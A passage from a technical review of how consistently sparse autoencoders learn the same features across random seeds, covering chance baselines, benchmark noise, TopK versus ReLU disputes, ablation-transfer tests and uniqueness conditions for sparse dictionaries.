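The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a counterpart and 0 otherwise. In their main experiment they trained 96 SAEs, so each anchor feature had 95 opportunities to reappear. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%, or no more than four reappearances. They match features using only nearest neighbours and decoder directions, so their results are not directly comparable with a shared fraction that also requires the encoders to agree.

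Features with similar decoder directions can respond to different inputs. If a feature is active on 5% of tokens in one run and its counterpart in another run is active on 1%, at most a fifth of the tokens that activate either feature can activate both, even if their decoder directions are identical. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, therefore reports the correlation between the activations of the best-matched features alongside the cosine similarity of their directions.

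### What unrelated dictionaries would score

Scoring two random dictionaries against each other shows how much agreement chance produces. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry the squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$. In high dimensions, the cosine is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and the chance that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$.

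A nearest-neighbour search has $F$ chances to find a high cosine. The expected number above $t$ is about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$, and the largest cosine typically lies near the point where this number is 1:

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For $F$ = 16,384 directions in $d$ = 768 dimensions, this gives 0.159. The average maximum is lower, about 0.14, because the formula overestimates the chance of extreme values. The number of dimensions matters much more than the size of the dictionary. Doubling $F$ raises the estimate only to 0.165, while halving $d$ raises it to 0.225.

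In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a more precise baseline from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. The predictions came within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

Liu reports agreement as a multiple of this baseline, which shows whether a score beats chance but can mislead when comparing networks with different dimensions. In a small network with 128 dimensions, an MMCS of 0.73 was 2.44 times the baseline, so chance would have given 0.30. In Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline. The largest dictionary there had at most about 10,000 directions, so the MMCS was at most about 0.63. Because the larger network had a higher multiple but a lower MMCS, a report should give both numbers.

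The baseline for the shared fraction at 0.7 is practically zero, because in 768 dimensions a cosine of 0.7 lies 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, however, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If both dictionaries lay in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the formula would give 0.44 instead of 0.16, even if they had nothing else in common. As a stricter control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cut-offs, many features were stable in the trained network, but the stable fraction fell sharply in the random one. The stability must therefore come mostly from what GPT-2 had learned, not from its architecture or the SAE method.

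Dead features can distort any score that uses weights alone, so they should be left out. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that a feature that never activates still has a decoder direction, even though it has no effect on the output. Suppose the working features of two SAEs match at 0.90, but a fifth of the features in each are dead and still point in random directions. MMCS would then be about 0.75. If the two SAEs had started from the same seed, dead features whose directions never changed during training would match perfectly and raise the score.

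### Agreement can lag behind reconstruction

Researchers often stop training an SAE when its reconstruction error stops improving, which can be too early to measure agreement. Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. One possible reason is that many dictionaries reconstruct the activations almost equally well, so minimizing the error only weakly favours any particular one.

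Short training can also create false patterns. In Pythia-410M, agreement after short training appeared to depend on whether the dictionary's size passed a threshold relative to the number of dimensions the activations use. With enough training, dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times that number all reached similar multiples of the baseline.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found the same delay when computing power was limited and the SAEs trained on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training brought the decoder directions closer together, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind. The study also appeared as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two titles are not independent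 confirmations.

Agreement can also rise and then fall. When Liu's training procedure revived dead features, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then dropped below the level of SAEs trained without revival. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have suggested that revival greatly improves agreement. Liu attributes the jump to the training dynamics, not to learned structure. A common way to revive a feature is to point it at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. If both runs choose similar inputs, their revived features will briefly point in similar directions, which could explain the jump.

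### How many runs are enough

The ten pairs formed from five runs are not independent, because each run appears in four of them. Suppose four runs agree with one another at 0.80, while a fifth agrees with each of them at only 0.60. The average over the ten pairs is 0.72, and treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.03. A better method is to leave out one run at a time and see how the average changes. It rises to 0.80 without the fifth run and falls to 0.70 without any one of the others, which gives a standard error of 0.08. This estimate is more than twice as large because it accounts for the four low values all coming from the same run.

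Adding runs is the only way to reduce uncertainty about what another seed would produce. Paulo and Belrose's main experiment used nine runs, which give 36 pairs but only nine random starts. The thousands of features in each dictionary do not reduce this uncertainty either, since they all come from the same training run.

For a single feature, the number of other runs limits what its absence can show. If a feature has a probability $p$ of reappearing in each independent run, the chance that it is missing from all $N$ is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

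$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

A feature found in 0 of 2 other runs could still have a reappearance rate of up to 0.78. This upper bound falls to 0.31 with 0 of 8 runs and to about 0.03 with 0 of 95. Two extra runs are enough to estimate the average agreement roughly, but not to call a particular feature unstable.

Selecting the missing features from a large dictionary makes the problem worse. A feature that reappears half the time has a 25% chance of being absent from both of two runs. In a dictionary of 1,000 such features, about 250 would seem never to reappear. Anyone who selects missing features for closer study should therefore check them against new runs that weren't used to select them.

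### Noise in the scores themselves

Some studies compare SAEs by their benchmark scores instead of their directions. Those scores also depend on random choices, such as which examples and features the benchmark uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured this noise by running SAEBench, the standard set of tests, five times on one unchanged SAE.

The noise varied widely between tests. One test trains simple classifiers on a few SAE features to measure how well those features capture known concepts. With five features, its average accuracy was 0.800, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Another test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the features most closely linked to one category and measures whether this harms recognition of that category more than recognition of others. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, with a standard deviation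 of 0.021.

Chanin calculates how far apart two single scores must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ reflects the noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual 95% multiplier when $s$ is estimated from five runs. The classifier test can detect a difference of 0.008, but Targeted Probe Perturbation can only detect differences of at least 0.083, which is almost as large as the score itself.

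Retraining adds more variation. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a type with smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between versions that was clearly larger than the noise. On several of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. This would happen 37.5% of the time if the best version were random, so results like these provide no reason to prefer any version.

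The choice of seed can also have a large effect in applied work. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested how well directions from 15 dictionaries could control a network's behaviour. With dictionary size and sparsity fixed, changing only the seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than the advantage the study was testing for. Every dictionary beat a random direction, but only two of the 15 beat the much simpler method of subtracting one group's average activation from another's.

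Similar benchmark scores are not evidence of similar dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept parts of an SAE, such as its decoder, fixed at their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the network's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Two SAEs with different frozen random decoders would agree only at chance level, yet could have almost equal scores.

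Scores for individual features are particularly unreliable when language models produce them. In the usual procedure, one model describes a feature from examples that activate it, and another uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated this under different conditions and measured reliability as

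$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across conditions. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means all the variance in the scores comes from differences between features, and 0 means it all comes from the conditions.

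On Pythia-160M, drawing new examples from the same collection of text gave values between −0.02 and 0.35 for four kinds of score. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance.) For three of the four, the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as little as random selections would, which with about 250 features is 0.4 shared features on average. For most scores, rewording the descriptions mattered much less than drawing new examples.

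These results are compatible with Chanin's, where the average score from this kind of procedure had a standard deviation of only 0.004, because errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average. If each feature's score had an independent error of 0.1, the average over 1,000 features would have an error of about 0.003. Researchers can therefore compare the average scores of shared and unshared features, but a difference in score between one feature and its counterpart in another run may be just noise.

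Readers cannot detect this problem from the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions of the same feature stayed similar across conditions even when the scores changed substantially.

### Older methods for unstable results

Like SAE training, independent component analysis can return different results from different random starts. It separates a recording into components that are as statistically independent as possible. Icasso, which Himberg and Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, repeats the analysis many times with new starting values, resampled data, or both. It then clusters the components from all runs by the absolute correlation between every pair. A cluster's quality is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to components outside it. For example, a cluster with an average similarity of 0.95 inside and 0.15 outside would score 0.80.

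Icasso groups features from all runs together, so it can reveal a feature whose counterparts in different runs do not resemble one another. But comparing every pair of features takes a lot of computation. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained contain about 1.6 million features, or 1.2 trillion pairs.

Consensus clustering, from the same year, repeatedly groups random subsamples of a dataset and records how often each pair of items lands in the same group when both are present. Frequencies near 0 or 1 indicate a stable grouping. In 2014, Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues showed that the method can report apparently stable groups in data with no real groups. As with MMCS, the score means little without a baseline from structureless data.

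The closest relative of the reappearance rate is stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. It repeatedly chooses relevant variables using random halves of the data and keeps those chosen in more than a fraction $\pi$ of the repetitions. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant variables it keeps is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

where $p$ is the number of variables and $q$ is the average number chosen per repetition. With 1,000 variables, 50 chosen each time and a threshold of 90%, this is about three.

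No comparable guarantee exists for SAE features. A variable such as blood pressure is the same variable in every repetition, but an SAE feature must first be matched across runs, and that matching is uncertain. Stability selection also changes the data each time, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the starting weights. Even a feature with a reappearance rate near 1 might therefore not appear if the SAE were trained on another sample of text.

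## How much dictionaries differ between training runs

Researchers who trained SAEs that differed only in their seed found that from 30% to more than 90% of features were shared. These percentages are not directly comparable because the size, type and training of the SAEs varied between studies, and researchers counted agreement in different ways.

### The shared fraction in Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose ran their main experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used 8 billion tokens to train SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP. An MLP is the block in each layer that processes every token's vector separately. Two runs with different initial weights shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which tests both encoder and decoder directions. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose first reported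 both numbers in January 2025 and kept them in the version published at ICLR in 2026.

An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, reported 53% for what looks like the same Pythia experiment. Both descriptions list the same model, layer, dictionary size, data and matching rule, so some unrecorded detail probably caused the difference. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore mean very little.

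Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. If every feature in one run had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would be missing from all of them, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. The actual figure was about 35%, so some features are much more likely to appear than others. If 42% is typical of all pairs of runs, the remaining 65% of features reappeared in about two thirds of the other runs on average.

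The number of unique features fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique however many runs were added. Nine runs are few for that extrapolation, however, because a feature missing from the other eight may still appear occasionally in further runs.

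Many of the unshared features are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and tested the descriptions on 200 new texts, half of which activated the feature. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The matching had to pair it with some feature in the other run, but the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. The partner's description, which scored 0.56, was about single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no single feature for these citations. Paulo and Belrose picked pairs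 with a high score in one run and a low score in the other, so the example shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

### A much higher score on the same model

Song and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but reported a mean matched cosine of 0.82 and concluded that high consistency is achievable. Paulo and Belrose had concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a universal list of the network's features. The two experiments differ in almost everything except the model. (The residual stream is the vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to.)

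| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Training steps | About 122,000 | About 244,000 |
| Runs | 9 | 3 |
| Measure | Fraction of shared features | Mean cosine of matched decoder directions |
| Result | 42% | 0.82 |

The mean cosine and the shared fraction can give very different impressions of the same dictionaries. If 42% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.40, the mean would be 0.63. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the mean would be higher, but the shared fraction would be zero.

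The choice of measure explains only part of the conflict, though. In the Pythia SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained, features with the same partner in both matchings had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others had 0.33. The overall mean must lie between these values, so it was below the 0.82 that Song and colleagues found. (The lower averages include encoder cosines, which may account for some of the gap.)

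In one pair of runs, Song and colleagues found that 83% of matched features had a decoder cosine above 0.58. Since the mean cosine was 0.82, at least half of all features must have been above 0.7, and the true share is probably much higher. Fewer would meet the stricter rule, which also applies to the encoders, but these dictionaries probably still agree more than the ones in which 42% of features met it.

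Several setup differences could have caused this. Song and colleagues used half as many features. They trained on fewer tokens but in much smaller batches, so they took twice as many steps. They also tried six sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement, so their 0.82 is closer to the best this kind of SAE can achieve than to what a researcher would get with settings chosen for other reasons.

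### Width, sparsity and training length

To separate these influences, Paulo and Belrose changed one setting at a time on Pythia. Agreement fell when they added features to the dictionary and when they raised $k$, the number of features active on each input. It rose with longer training.

The effect of width remains visible under a more lenient rule. EleutherAI tested dictionaries of up to 131,000 features without the 0.7 cut-off, so a feature only needed to have the same partner in both matchings. At the largest size, more than 30% of features still failed this test. Testing larger dictionaries was impractical because matching two dictionaries of that size took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

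Comparing Llama with Pythia is a much weaker test of width, because the model and the training text changed too. Song and colleagues found that agreement can fall only slightly with a wider dictionary on a larger model. Their TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features, four times as many as on Pythia, but the mean cosine fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. They also chose $k$ again for Gemma, which may have offset some of the effect of width.

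On Pythia, the best $k$ was 20, the smallest of the six values tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. On Gemma, the best was 80, and 20 and 40 did worse, so lowering $k$ raises agreement only up to a point.

Feature absorption is one possible cause of disagreement between runs. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for "lion". On "lion", the specific feature may activate in place of the general one, even though the word starts with L. If absorption affected different words in different runs, their features would differ.

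Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between runs. Earlier research had found more absorption in SAEs with fewer active features or longer training, but both changes made their runs agree more. Only the effect of width fits the absorption explanation, since wider dictionaries have more absorption and less agreement. They also found no direct evidence of absorption in their SAEs, though they note that the existing test may not suit SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

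The layer mattered less than these settings. Agreement on Pythia was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, SAEs trained on MLP outputs agreed more than those trained on the residual stream. This was not true of Pythia, so the different training sites are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two Pythia studies.

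### Rare and frequent features

Features that are active more often tend to agree better. For their TopK SAEs on Pythia, Song and colleagues grouped matched features by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

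One likely reason is that rarer features have fewer training examples. In 500 million training tokens, a feature that is active once per million tokens has 500 examples, while one that is active 26,700 times per million has more than 13 million. However, the two extreme groups, with means of 0.51 and 0.96, together contain only 1% of the features. For the other 99%, the group means range from 0.74 to 0.89.

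Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between how often a feature is active and whether other runs also learn it. Most features with counterparts in all eight other runs were active often, and most of the rarest features had no counterparts. But a significant number of unshared features were active more often than features that appeared in every run. EleutherAI had suggested that in these cases the runs divide the same concepts in different ways, though it had no good way to test this.

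Song and colleagues' method could hide such features because it gave each matched pair the lower of its two frequencies. If a feature active 5,000 times per million tokens had no real counterpart, the matching might pair it with a leftover feature active only twice per million. The pair would then count as rare, and its low cosine would lower the average of the rarest group instead of a frequent one.

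Frequency also does not measure how much a feature matters to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues tested importance more directly and found that recurring features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction.

### Agreement needs more data than reconstruction

To find out how much data an SAE needs, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They matched the features from each smaller run with those from the 500-million-token run. The table gives the percentage of features that met the rule used in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

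| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, the mean cosine between matched decoder directions in the BatchTopK SAEs was 0.45, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The smaller run had therefore already learned rough versions of many features, though almost none met the strict rule.

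Reconstruction improved much sooner. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well the language model predicted text when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction, on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than deleting the activations. One ReLU SAE scored 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. That SAE had more than 1,200 active features per token, which makes reconstruction easy, but the BatchTopK SAEs showed a similar pattern.

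Other common tests did not reveal these differences either. Scores for how well descriptions predict a feature's activity did not rise consistently with more training data, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher than the 500-million-token reference. Stopping at 25 million tokens because the scores looked good would produce a BatchTopK dictionary in which five out of six features had no close counterpart in the reference.

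The amount of data may not be the only cause of the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and that they used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps, and 500 million are enough for about 244,000. If they did use each activation only once, the runs with less data were also much shorter, and training length could explain part of the result.

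The percentages also do not measure agreement between seeds, because each compares a smaller run with a larger one and the two may have shared a seed. If they did, two independent runs of 50 and 500 million tokens would probably share fewer than 29% of their BatchTopK features.

### The dispute over TopK and ReLU

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs shared more features between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

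Paulo and Belrose suggest that the sudden jumps in TopK activations may be responsible. When a feature drops from rank $k$ to $k+1$, its activation falls at once from a possibly large value to zero, whereas under ReLU it would shrink gradually. These jumps could make an already difficult optimization problem harder.

Earlier work also found ReLU SAEs to be stable. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained them on GPT-2 and found similar features across two seeds when they compared nearest neighbours. Paulo and Belrose cite this work among studies in which more than 90% of features were shared, and note that those dictionaries were smaller and of a different type. The difference in size was small in this case, as the dictionary had 46,080 directions, about 26,000 of which stayed active. The type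 of SAE and the more lenient measure are more likely to explain the greater overlap.

The training objective affected stability too. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the language model's final predictions, the features differed greatly between seeds. When they added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers, the features became similar again. Many different sets of features can apparently produce the same predictions, and training the SAE to preserve more of the network's internal activity excludes some of them.

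Song and colleagues compared seven types of SAE. These are the mean matched cosines for four of them, each at its best setting. JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that jumps are the main problem. JumpReLU also has a jump, at its threshold, but it did slightly better than ReLU on Pythia and much better on Gemma.

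Differences in how the researchers chose settings may explain part of the reversal. Paulo and Belrose compared the types at equal sparsity, while Song and colleagues compared each type at the sparsity that gave it the highest agreement. On Pythia, the best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have raised the score. But the limited range of penalties cannot explain the result on Gemma, where the best settings for both TopK and ReLU lay inside the range they tried and TopK still led by 0.22.

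Dead features are another possible explanation. Song and colleagues found more dead or very rare features in the ReLU SAEs, and their score includes them. If the live ReLU features agreed as well as the TopK features, at 0.82, and the dead ones only at chance, about 0.14, then about half of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.47. Song and colleagues do not report how many features were dead, so the live ReLU features could be almost as stable as the TopK features or much less stable.

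In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the ReLU SAEs matched their reference better than the BatchTopK SAEs at every amount of data, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose. But some of the ReLU SAEs had 900 to 1,300 active features per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of SAE type from the effect of sparsity.

A fair test would train both types on the same activations at several matched sparsity levels, leave out dead features, and report both the mean cosine and the shared fraction. Until someone does this, there is no good basis for calling either type more stable in general. A researcher who needs a stable dictionary should measure agreement at the exact settings they use.

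### A dictionary with 15 features

If wide dictionaries differ more between training runs, very narrow ones should differ little. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used tiny TopK SAEs to sort the sentences in a language model's written reasoning into types, such as "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results". They averaged each sentence's token activations and trained the SAEs on these averages, with at most three features active at a time.

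Venhoff and colleagues tested stability by training a 15-feature SAE with five different seeds on layer 16 of the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the lowest count for any pair of runs was 12. The mean cosine similarity was 0.886. They attribute the higher match rate, compared with 30% for Llama, to their much smaller dictionary.

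However, a cosine of 0.7 may be very easy to reach in these SAEs. Venhoff and colleagues also compared the directions within each dictionary, hoping that low cosines would indicate distinct categories, but they abandoned this measure because the values were consistently near 1.0. If the same was true of the SAEs in the stability test, all 15 directions pointed almost the same way, and even deliberately wrong pairs would have counted as matches. The mean of 0.886 would then be lower than the similarity between different features of a single run.

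Scoring wrong pairs would show whether the categories are reproducible. They would be if each feature's true partner had a cosine of 0.89 and the other 14 candidates averaged 0.3. If the other candidates averaged 0.85, the high matching rate would be almost no evidence that the categories are reproducible.

### Whether matched features have the same meaning

Even when the directions of two features genuinely match, the features may not mean the same thing. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each feature from the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They then had the same model rate the similarity of the two descriptions in each matched pair from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings for 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity.

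| Cosine of the matched pair | Pairs in the range | Mean similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The descriptions of paired features became more alike as the features' cosine similarity rose. In one pair with a low cosine, the first feature responded to mathematical symbols in LaTeX and the second to the structure of program code. Pairs with high cosines often had nearly identical descriptions, for example that both features responded to phrases about future events.

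The table cannot show whether 0.7 is a good cut-off, because its highest range runs from 0.58 to 1 and contains 83% of all pairs. The 20 pairs sampled from that range could include many near-perfect matches and only a few pairs near the cut-off. Paulo and Belrose give one example near the cut-off, a pair with a cosine of 0.75 whose features both responded to percent signs after numbers. However, they picked this pair for its high description scores.

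The descriptions also rest only on the strongest activations. Two features could share their ten strongest examples and still respond to different texts at lower activation levels. A language model would describe both the same way, even though removing one from the network could have a different effect from removing the other.

### Removing a feature and removing its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested these effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a set of vectors, one for each small patch. DINOv2 adds one more vector for the whole image. In each of three settings, Li trained five L1-penalized SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Li then paired each sampled feature with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

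The test runs an image through the network up to the layer on which the SAEs were trained. The first SAE calculates how active the chosen feature is on each patch. The test multiplies this activation by the feature's direction, subtracts the result from the patch's vector, and runs the remaining layers. The resulting change in the network's output is $\delta$. The test then returns to the network's original activations and removes the matched feature in the same way, using the second SAE's activations, to get a second change, $\delta'$.

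Over a set of 500 images that neither SAE had seen in training, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half its size, the error is 0.25. If removing the match has no effect, the error is 1. If the two changes are equally large but perpendicular, the error is 2.

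| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Features active per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs | 8% | 33% | 58% |

The SAEs with the most active features agreed least, as in the Pythia experiments with larger $k$. But the settings also differ in network, layer or width, so sparsity may not be the cause. The amount of data could also matter, because each DINOv2 SAE trained repeatedly on only about one million different vectors. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that more varied data would let more pairs pass.

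As on Pythia, the same features tended to pass in every comparison. If each feature in the first setting had an independent 12% chance of passing with each of the four other SAEs, only about 0.02% would pass with all four. In fact, 8% did.

The pass rates depend somewhat on the error limit. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 would reduce them to 7.5% in the first setting and 61% in the third. Raising it to 0.5 would increase them to 16% and 75%.

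Li used several controls to check that unrelated features do not pass. One replaced the second SAE with an SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Another kept the trained SAEs but paired each feature with a different feature's match. None of these 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, while 11%, 45% and 70% of the correct pairs for the same features passed in the three settings.

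Li also checked that the test rejects pairs of features with the same direction but different activity. In a copy of each SAE, Li moved the encoder rows to other features and left the decoder directions in place. Every feature then had a decoder cosine of 1 with its counterpart, but none of the 640 pairs passed the test.

In the three settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, so the usual 0.7 cut-off did not exclude any pairs with matching effects. But many pairs above the cut-off had different effects, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

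A formula for the error at the layer where the feature is removed helps explain why. It is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all patches, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51 at this layer, even if they are active on exactly the same patches.

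Later layers can shrink or enlarge the difference, but usually not enough to change the outcome. Li predicted that a pair would pass the full test whenever its error at the edited layer was at most 0.25. This prediction was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines, with a decoder threshold of 0.96 that Li had fitted on a separate setting, was wrong for 57 to 86 pairs. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it was also wrong less often than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of features.

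The layer rule can still miss a real difference. For one pair, the error was 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on images not used to select the pair. Anyone replacing a feature with its match in an important application should therefore also test the network's output.

A feature without a good match might be spread over several features of the second SAE. Li tested this by replacing the single match with up to eight features, and then with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. The number of passing pairs hardly changed with eight features and rose only slightly with the weighted sum, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most successful setting. Among pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less in the encoder or decoder, the weighted sum passed in at most 11 cases per setting. In these SAEs, combining features from the second SAE rarely reproduced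 the effect of a feature that had no close match there.

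## When the data determine a unique dictionary

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries because several fit the data equally well, or because one fits best but training does not reach it. Mathematicians have found conditions that rule out the first possibility. SAEs trained on language models meet some of these conditions and clearly fail others, and some are impossible to check.

### The spark condition

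Uniqueness can fail even within one dictionary, when the same activation has two descriptions. Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If each activation is a multiple of one direction, that direction is unambiguous, because no two of the three lie on the same line. If an activation can combine two directions, (0.6, 0.8) equals both $d_3$ and $0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2$.

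The spark condition rules out such cases. Call a list of coefficients $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them differ from zero. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if, for all $k$-sparse lists $f$ and $f'$,

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

The condition means that two different combinations of at most $k$ directions never give the same activation. The difference between two such combinations involves up to $2k$ directions, so the condition holds exactly when no set of at most $2k$ directions contains one that is a weighted sum of the others. The three directions above satisfy this for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$.

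*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition if the space has at least $2k$ dimensions. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, which is enough for any $k$ up to 384. But a dictionary can satisfy the condition only narrowly, which matters whenever reconstruction is imperfect.

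### Why varied examples leave only one dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when two different dictionaries can explain the same data. Song and colleagues adapted the resulting theorem to SAEs. Let $A$ and $A'$ be dictionaries with $m$ directions that both satisfy the spark condition at sparsity $k$. The theorem says that there is a set of

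$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

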